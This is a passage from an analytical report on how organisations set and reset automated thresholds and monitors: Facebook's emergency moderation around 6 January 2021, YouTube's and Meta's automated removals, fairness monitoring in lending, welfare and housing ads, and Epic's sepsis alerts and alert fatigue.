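The weakness was that the reset rule used only recent data. Falling user reports in December showed that the surge after the vote was over, but not whether another would follow. Facebook knew when Congress would certify the result, and Rosen wrote that the company had expected a dispute and planned for one. If the rule had required both calm signals and a completed handover of power, the comment freeze would have stayed on through 6 January.

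### Would keeping the measures have mattered?

Ciaran O'Connor, an analyst at the London think tank the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told ABC News that keeping the emergency limits might have prevented some of the extremism on 6 January. He called the rollback "entirely irresponsible". Facebook's researchers had concluded that Stop the Steal, the movement to overturn the election result, helped incite the attack. Facebook removed the movement's first large group, but copies remained on the platform through 6 January. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how the company had handled one item in a long list of precautions. He said the people who broke the law and those who incited them were responsible.

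Better evidence comes from a study of roughly one billion posts that American adults shared on Facebook between July 2020 and February 2021. González-Bailón and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, traced how each post spread. They divided those months into periods of ordinary and emergency moderation and compared posts that had been reshared at least 100 times.

| Period | Moderation | Average reshares of a false post | Average reshares of a political post |
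|---|---|---|---|
| July to 8 October 2020 | Ordinary | 770 | 735 |
| 9 October to 9 December | Emergency | 495 | 674 |
| 10 to 31 December | Partly relaxed | 572 | 583 |
| January 2021 | Emergency | 534 | 645 |

False posts spread less widely under emergency moderation and somewhat more widely when Facebook relaxed it. The number of widely shared false posts fell by about 90% between July and December, but much of that period came before the emergency measures began, so the measures can't explain the whole decline. Facebook changed many things at once and would not give the academics on the team further details. David Lazer, one of the study's leaders, told Northeastern University that the measures had "pretty dramatic effects" but that nobody could say which had mattered.

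The comparison also concerns false claims, not calls for violence, and it can't show how many people would have stayed away from the Capitol. It does support the narrower criticism that Facebook relaxed measures that were probably working.

Restoring restrictions after the attack was a poor substitute for keeping them in place. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found that Facebook posts receive 90% of their engagement within 30 hours of publication. In an ordinary period before the attack, removals prevented only 21% of the engagement that the removed posts would otherwise have received. When Facebook began taking down older posts nearly a week after the attack, those removals prevented less than 1%. The paper therefore recommends looking into ways to slow the spread of posts. An automatic comment freeze has a similar advantage over removal because it limits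 a discussion before anyone has reviewed each comment.

Frances Haugen, the former employee who disclosed the internal documents, told the Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook preferred demoting posts to removing them because it feared criticism for removing harmless posts by accident. She said the company did this even though it knew that demotion was ineffective. If she is right, visible false positives influenced Facebook more than harms it had failed to prevent, as the hypothesis in the first section predicts. Facebook, however, says that it lifted the measures because its signals had improved.

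### YouTube removes twice as many videos

YouTube's software normally finds videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, YouTube let the software remove more videos by itself rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check. It accepted "over-enforcement" as a result, MyJoyOnline reported. U.S. Bank, by contrast, had dealt with its shortage of investigators by capping its alerts.

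YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, and its software was the first to detect 95% of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* also reported figures on appeals, which give some idea of how many removals were mistaken.

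| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | About 3% | About 3% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

People appealed about the same share of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. This is good evidence that the software was making more mistakes per removal, not just removing more videos.

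The number of mistakes is much harder to estimate. The reinstated videos made up 1.4% of removals, which is roughly the minimum share that were mistakes. If unappealed videos had been wrongly removed as often as appealed ones, half of all removals would have been mistakes. That is almost certainly too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. YouTube could have narrowed this range by having people check a random sample of removed videos.

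In September 2020 YouTube began returning more decisions to human reviewers. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, said that machines were less precise than people and that the company had knowingly accepted some extra wrongful removals to protect its users. YouTube had adopted the strict setting because it was short of reviewers, so it was reasonable to relax it as they returned.

### Meta decides to remove less

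On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its triggers for automatic removal. In a video, he complained that governments and established media had pushed for ever more censorship (Zuckerberg, 2025, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*). Meta's filters, which had looked for any violation of its rules, would now concentrate on illegal material and severe violations, and Meta would generally wait for a user to report anything milder. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing a post, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on speech about gender and sexual identity. Many people saw the changes as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration, according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased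 moderation* (2026).

Meta did have a problem with false positives. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, and raised the thresholds for others. In some cases it required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

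If a platform waits for reports before reviewing a post, most people who will ever see the post may have seen it by the time anyone reviews it. Reports also help only if somebody acts on them, and Meta had seldom acted when users reported scam messages.

### What Meta's figures can show

A company can make fewer mistakes just by removing fewer posts. Suppose Meta had been removing 1,000 posts, 850 correctly and 150 by mistake, and then cut its mistakes by 75%, to about 38. If its precision rose from 85% to 95%, it would now remove about 750 posts, about 710 of them correctly. If precision rose only to 90%, it would remove about 375 posts, about 340 of them correctly. SMEX makes the same criticism, that Meta's numbers improved partly because it was looking for fewer violations. Facebook's removals of hateful posts fell to 3.4 million in early 2025, the lowest quarterly figure since 2018, according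 to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

Precision is therefore a better measure than the number of mistakes. Meta's first worldwide figures, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the middle of 2026, precision had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The improvement may have been small, because the earlier estimate implied a precision of 80 to 90%. At this scale, even 90% precision leaves many people with a grievance. The two platforms together had more than 570,000 false positives a day in the third quarter of 2025, based on Meta's counts of over 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, reported in Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

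Precision doesn't measure misses, so Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules, by having people label samples of content. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter, which Meta said was largely because reviewers had begun to label the samples differently. Meta's later reports don't list bullying among the categories that changed noticeably.

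Violent and graphic content rose much more. The figure fell for a time at the end of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
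| April to June 2025 | Rose again | Efforts to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The latest figure, 1 view in 500, is about three times the first, which was about 1 in 1,500. Meta acknowledged in 2025 that the looser triggers caused some of that increase. The rest is hard to interpret because Meta changed how it measured prevalence over that period. In March 2026 it also said that AI would help with the measurement in future reports. If the AI that labels the samples misses the same violations as the AI that removes posts, prevalence will look too low. People could test for this by labelling some of the samples independently.

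Prevalence also depends on what the rules forbid. When Meta permits a kind of insult that it used to ban, the insult no longer counts towards the figure, even if just as many people see it. Prevalence is also an average over all views, so it can hide a sharp rise in harm to a small group. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, from the six months before the changes and the six months after. It found that violent threats had quadrupled and harassment had more than doubled, eNCA reported. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025.

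Both findings can be true, because comments on 100 politicians are a tiny fraction of what people see on Facebook. The comparison doesn't prove that the new policy caused the threats, since the second period also included the start of a divisive presidency. A fairer test would compare threats on Facebook with threats against the same politicians on a platform that had kept its rules.

After Meta loosened its triggers, it measured both kinds of error. Most of the organisations in the earlier cases had no such estimate or hid it. Meta acknowledged that loosening the triggers had increased violent content, and it later adjusted its software. But Meta chooses the samples, definitions and explanations, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

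### People banned by mistake

The loosened triggers mostly concerned milder violations. Meta kept using automation against severe ones such as child exploitation, where a false accusation does the most damage. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Athenia Rodney, who had run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened.

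Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, saying they had broken its fraud rules. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

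Meta had announced that same month that AI would make more decisions about accounts, including appeals, and it later laid off thousands of staff, some of whom had done this work. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He also said Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had asked about. That is a fair defence of the new software, but the Hansons' main difficulty was the reset rule. If similar software handles both the first decision and the appeal, it may well repeat its mistake.

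Child abuse is so serious that Meta has good reason to act on less than certain evidence. In the first half of 2026, it took action on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content and found over 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). Even if 99% of those actions were correct, 332,000 would have been wrong, though they may have affected fewer accounts because one account can post many items. Raising the threshold for action would spare some innocent people but leave more abuse material online. Meta could avoid much of that trade-off by suspending accounts quickly and having a person review any appeal before an account is deleted.

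Meta's published precision figures count pieces of content, so they don't show how often the company bans the wrong person. In late 2025, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, agreed to examine for the first time how the company disables accounts.

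## Fairness monitoring in lending, welfare and housing ads

A fairness monitor compares how a system treats different groups, such as men and women, and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a limit. It can only detect patterns across many decisions, whereas most of the triggers in the earlier cases checked one payment, post or advertiser at a time. This makes it harder to tell whether an alarm is real and how to respond.

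### The four-fifths rule and small groups

The best-known limit is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed for hiring. It flags a group if its selection rate is under 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 45 / 60 = 0.75, so the rule flags the gap.

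A flag doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that a lender can lawfully consider, such as existing debts. The result also depends on which outcome the monitor counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 94% of another, the ratio is 0.96 and the lender passes easily, but it rejects the second group three times as often. The choice of outcome matters for fraud models, where being selected is the harmful outcome.

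In small groups, chance alone often produces a flag. Suppose groups A and B have 20 people each, and everyone has a 50% chance of approval. If the lender happens to approve 8 people from A and 11 from B, the ratio is 0.73. To find how often A falls below four fifths of B, take each possible number of approvals in B, multiply its probability by the probability that A gets fewer than four fifths as many, and add up the results:

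```
P(A is flagged) = sum over y from 0 to 20 of P(B = y) × P(A < 0.8 × y)
```

A has a 23% chance of falling below four fifths of B. B is equally likely to fall below four fifths of A, so a monitor that checks for gaps in either direction would raise a false alarm 46% of the time. Larger groups make false alarms less common, but a stricter limit makes them more common again.

| People in each group | Chance that A falls below 80% of B | Chance that A falls below 90% of B |
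|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 35% |
| 100 | 6% | 23% |
| 500 | Under 0.1% | 5% |

Real gaps are also easy to miss in small groups. If group A's true approval rate were 35% and group B's were 50%, the four-fifths rule would fail to flag the gap 37% of the time with 20 people in each group.

Monitors therefore often add a test of statistical significance, which estimates how likely such a large gap would be if the true rates were equal. This test has the opposite weakness in very large groups. With 500,000 people in each group, a difference between 5.0% and 5.1% is statistically significant, though few people would consider it important. A sensible monitor flags a gap only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

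In the four cases below, an organisation or an outside reviewer monitored a system for unfair gaps, but none of the monitors could stop the system automatically.

| System | Who set the limit | What followed an alarm | Who could decide to continue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart's lending model | An outside monitor proposed it and Upstart adopted it | A search for a fairer model | Upstart | Upstart rejected the monitor's test for when to adopt a fairer model |
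| UK fraud model for benefit advances | The department, by judgement | An internal assessment | The department | The department kept the model |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city, by judgement | A review after the pilot | The city | The city ended the project |
| Meta's housing ads | Meta and the US Justice Department | An explanation, then negotiations | Meta, unless a court intervened | Meta met its targets in the published reviews |

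### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Upstart is an American company whose AI model helps lenders decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. The model uses applicants' education as well as their finances. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, claimed that under Upstart's approach, graduates of historically Black colleges paid more than similar borrowers who had studied elsewhere. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test the model.

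The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation, published the agreement, to which it was a party. Under the agreement, the monitor would choose the tests. If the model disadvantaged a protected group, the monitor would look for an alternative that predicted just as well but disadvantaged the group less.

The monitor's limit was stricter than the four-fifths rule. It flagged a group if its approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's and the gap was statistically significant. An alarm obliged Upstart to look for a fairer model, but lending continued in the meantime. By the rule in the first section, a strict limit makes sense here because a needless search does much less harm than a needless halt to lending.

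The monitor, Relman Colfax, found an approval gap for Black applicants. It hadn't adjusted for creditworthiness, and it stressed that the gap didn't by itself show a violation of the law. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*).

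The monitor also found an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap. But Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future updates instead of the alternative. Upstart and the monitor then disagreed about how accurate a fairer model would have to be before Upstart should adopt it, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

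Suppose Upstart's model scores 80 on an accuracy test and a fairer model scores 79.5. Any test uses a limited sample of borrowers, so the true score of Upstart's model might lie between 79 and 81.

- The monitor would treat the fairer model as comparable, because 79.5 falls within the range in which the existing model might perform anyway.
- Upstart would measure the difference between the models directly. If both are tested on the same borrowers, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so the difference can be much more certain than either score. If it almost certainly lies between 0.3 and 0.7 points, the fairer model is slightly worse and Upstart would reject it.

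Upstart's method is better for testing whether one model is less accurate than the other. But the monitor described the legal question as whether the alternative would reasonably meet the same business need, and even a certain loss of accuracy can be too small to matter. The monitor noted that developers tune the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer one will often score a little lower. A lender that insists on equal accuracy would "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, however thorough its testing.

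Upstart replied that it sold accuracy, and that the lenders and investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to it. The monitor's estimates of how a switch would affect the business were mixed.

The monitor's method also has a weakness, because a range based on sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. A fairer model could pass with a small sample and fail with a large one, even if the loss of accuracy were the same. Some lenders avoid this by deciding in advance how much accuracy they are willing to lose. For example, a lender that tolerates a 5% decline before it rebuilds a model could accept the same decline for a fairer one.

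Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 90% limit. But because of the operating cost, it planned to use its newest technique for narrowing gaps only when a group's approval rate fell below 80% of the comparison group's. Between 80% and 90%, it would generally use an older method. The monitor recommended using the new technique whenever the rate fell below 90% of the comparison group's, if the technique worked as well as Upstart believed.

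The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination of this kind, which made it less likely that a federal regulator would settle the question.

### The UK keeps its fraud model

People in Britain who are waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk before it pays, according to its own description, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Staff review the requests the model flags. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch puts the number of people scored at about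 a million a year.

In February 2024 the department compared how the model treated different groups. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, it found statistically significant gaps in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. With so many requests, even a tiny gap could be statistically significant, so this finding alone doesn't show how unfair the model was.

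The department at first withheld the results, so the public couldn't judge the size of the gaps. It said only that they presented no "immediate concerns", which the legal charity Public Law Project criticised in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. Public Law Project later obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also found the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and that the department promised to publish its analysis of bias.

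In its *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions weighed the model's fairness gaps against the scale of fraud, the safeguards around the model and the delay for people whose requests the model referred. The department judged whether the gaps were acceptable overall rather than applying a limit that would switch the model off. It regarded the model as necessary and proportionate and kept using it.

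Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the assessment acknowledged the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, and compared this with how often staff then rejected the requests. Comparing rejection rates is a reasonable check. If staff reject 30 of every 100 referred requests from each group, the referrals are equally well founded on average, even if the model refers one group more often. If staff reject 30 of 100 from UK nationals but only 15 of 100 from non-UK nationals, the model probably refers non-UK nationals too readily.

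This check depends on staff judging fairly. If they know the model has flagged a request, or share a prejudice that shaped the model's training data, they may confirm its mistakes. The check also doesn't measure fraud among the people the model didn't refer. The department could test for both problems by having staff review a random sample of requests without knowing which the model had flagged.

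The department has a legitimate reason to screen for fraud, since Michigan and California lost billions after weakening their checks. But it runs the model and is responsible for preventing fraud, and it also decides how much unfairness is acceptable without involving the people who wait longer for money to pay their bills.

Outside scrutiny hasn't changed the outcome. The IMA, a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and sought assurances from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). It closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

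### Amsterdam abandons Smart Check

Amsterdam built its welfare model, Smart Check, after biased algorithms elsewhere in the Dutch welfare system had harmed innocent people. According to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, the city set out to show that it could avoid such harm. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information to pick out social assistance applications for a closer look. An employee then checked them, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

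Amsterdam checked its welfare model for bias before using it on real applicants. An early version treated migrants and men unfairly, according to a consultant's blog post, *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. If caseworkers had investigated migrants too readily, for example, reweighting could reduce the influence of those decisions on the model.

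Amsterdam then ran a pilot from April to August 2023. The blog post reports that the bias had reversed and was now against Dutch nationals and women. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the final analysis of bias as inconclusive. Both accounts can be true, because a five-month pilot can show a gap but involve too few people to rule out chance.

In the same evaluation, Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Ending it may therefore have led the city to investigate more innocent applicants, although the investigations might have been spread more fairly across groups.

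People close to the project disagreed about it. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) describes Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had advised the city informally for nearly two years, as shocked by the plan to score every welfare application. He saw "fundamental" problems in using the algorithm on real people. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought it could make the system more efficient and less biased, according to the Pulitzer Center.

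Amsterdam and the DWP both had ambiguous evidence of gaps, but they started from different defaults. Amsterdam had said it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens, so an unclear result counted against the model. The DWP was already using its model and considered whether the evidence was bad enough to justify giving it up. Stopping was also easier for Amsterdam, which could return to a method its staff already knew.

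Many organisations never reach this decision because they don't measure bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

### Meta's targets for housing ads

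In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in who saw housing ads. Advertisers chose a target audience, but Meta's software decided which of those people saw each ad, and the department alleged that this produced differences by sex and race. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, according to the department's web page on the case.

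Meta also agreed to build software called the Variance Reduction System. For each housing ad, it compares the groups that saw the ad with the groups that could have seen it:

```
variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|
```

Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the ad's views and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. The system then changes the ad's bids in Meta's auctions so that men receive more of its later views. Meta's correction was automatic, but ads with a large gap could keep running.

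Meta and the department negotiated the limits and tightened them in stages during 2023. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the final targets for ads with at least 300 views and reports Meta's results from May to August 2024.

| Variance | Target share of ads | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
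| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

A 10% variance limit allows large disparities. In the example above, men saw the ad only two thirds as often as women, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The limit protects small groups even less. If a group makes up 12% of the eligible audience, its share of an ad's views could fall to 2% without the variance exceeding 10%.

Missing a target would not have stopped any ads either. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta would have had to explain the failure and plan a remedy. If Meta failed in two consecutive four-month periods, the department could start a formal dispute, but it had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court. Meta could therefore have missed its targets for about ten months before a judge considered the matter.

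Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's results. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the department's consent. The firm reproduced Meta's reported figures exactly, but from summary data that Meta had supplied. It also tested parts of Meta's process on artificial data.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of identical ads and labelling one of each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. However, the researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the ads that ran with the system on, which may make the system look somewhat better than it is.

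Ads with the correction system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests of an ad for a hair product, both groups being compared saw the ad less. The targets allowed this because they measured how evenly Meta distributed an ad's views, not how many people saw it. Showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

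The targets also counted every ad equally, whatever its size. The race target allowed Meta to leave out roughly 19% of ads. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 79% of all views, though they didn't show that Meta had done this. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommended measuring the number of people reached and ensuring that large campaigns were covered. She also objected that the system did nothing about other kinds of discrimination, such as by disability.

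The settlement's four-year term ended on 27 June 2026. The agreement does not require Meta to meet the targets or pay a reviewer after that date, and it is unclear whether the company still does.

Job and credit ads suggest what may happen without enforceable targets. Meta voluntarily extended the system to these ads in October 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad three times under each label. Black users made up 60 to 65% of its audience with the system off and 43 to 44% when it ran as a housing ad, which was close to their estimated share of the eligible audience. When it ran as a job or credit ad, their share was 55 to 60%, so the voluntary version corrected only a small part of the gap.

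## Hospital sepsis alerts that staff stop answering

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. Hundreds of hospitals therefore use a model from Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, to score each patient's risk every 15 minutes. If the score crosses a threshold the hospital has set, an alert prompts staff to consider sepsis. The alert is a soft stop, so it helps only if someone responds.

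### Michigan tests the alerts

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have to examine eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that staff would have to evaluate 109 patients per case if they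 re-examined patients every time the score was high, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours.

Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of the 843 were for patients who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, so the alert might have sped up treatment for about 1 in 38 of all flagged patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis at the moment clinicians recognised it. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion.

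Epic disputed the study's conclusions. It said the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alerts, and that its system had helped save thousands of lives. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model had already missed two thirds of the cases and would then have missed more.

Even this weak model's alerts might have been worth answering, provided staff checked the 38th patient as carefully as the first. At ten minutes per check, they would spend a little over six hours for every patient whose treatment they might speed up, and research links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in deaths.

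### Why Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020

The University of Michigan hospital switched the alerts off three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) blamed dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it processes in use. The model was trained on patients in whom fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. COVID-19 changed that relationship, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI withdrew the model.

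*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that the nurses' workload had grown. It compared one week, about three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case, with another about three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to 14%. The share rose to 21%, so the number of flagged patients must also have increased.

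Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra alerts were accurate. They noted that even accurate ones might have prompted the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

The pause was probably reasonable. At the accuracy measured before the pandemic, staff would have had about 150 fewer flagged patients to check each week, and the hospital would have lost the chance to treat about four patients a week sooner. The alerts had probably become less informative since then, and nurses had less time. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, switched off its fraud checks that month just as its alarms were becoming more likely to be real.

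### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set each one's threshold at the level that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

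| Health system | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case due within 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. At the same detection rate, the old version's precision was only 7 to 14%. A threshold of 37 at Emory caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 14 at Michigan, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more alerts than it expected.

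The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught only about 42% of all cases there.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, before deciding whether to show its alerts to staff. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, it caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of visits, and about 1 in 9 flagged patients had sepsis. At every threshold, at least half of the alerts were false.

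Hospitals often try to reduce the burden by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, though they point out that it can't make the alerts more accurate. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied three hospitals near Boston that used the version without local training. When they evaluated each prediction separately, the model produced 24 false alerts for every real one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours, it became barely better than chance at predicting who was about to develop sepsis.

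Suppose a patient sets off a false alert at 8 a.m., and the hospital mutes the model for that patient until 4 p.m. If the patient develops sepsis at 2 p.m., staff will have missed a useful warning that the model might have given at noon. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alerts first, so muting can silence the model for the patients who need it most.

None of these three studies measured whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

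### Habit and judgement

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms that are frequent and mostly false. Researchers often measure it by the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when a clinician prescribes a drug. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. Reviewers judged from 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that staff are ignoring useful warnings.

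A better test is whether clinicians treat good and bad alerts differently. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023 at a large Alabama hospital, where clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Most of these overrides may have been right, since only about 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70% the patient had received the prescribed drug before.

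Clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts for patients who had received the drug and 98.8% for those with no record of it. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. Doctors told the researchers that they often expected an alert and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss it. The overrides look more like habit than judgement, although the records can't show what each doctor was thinking.

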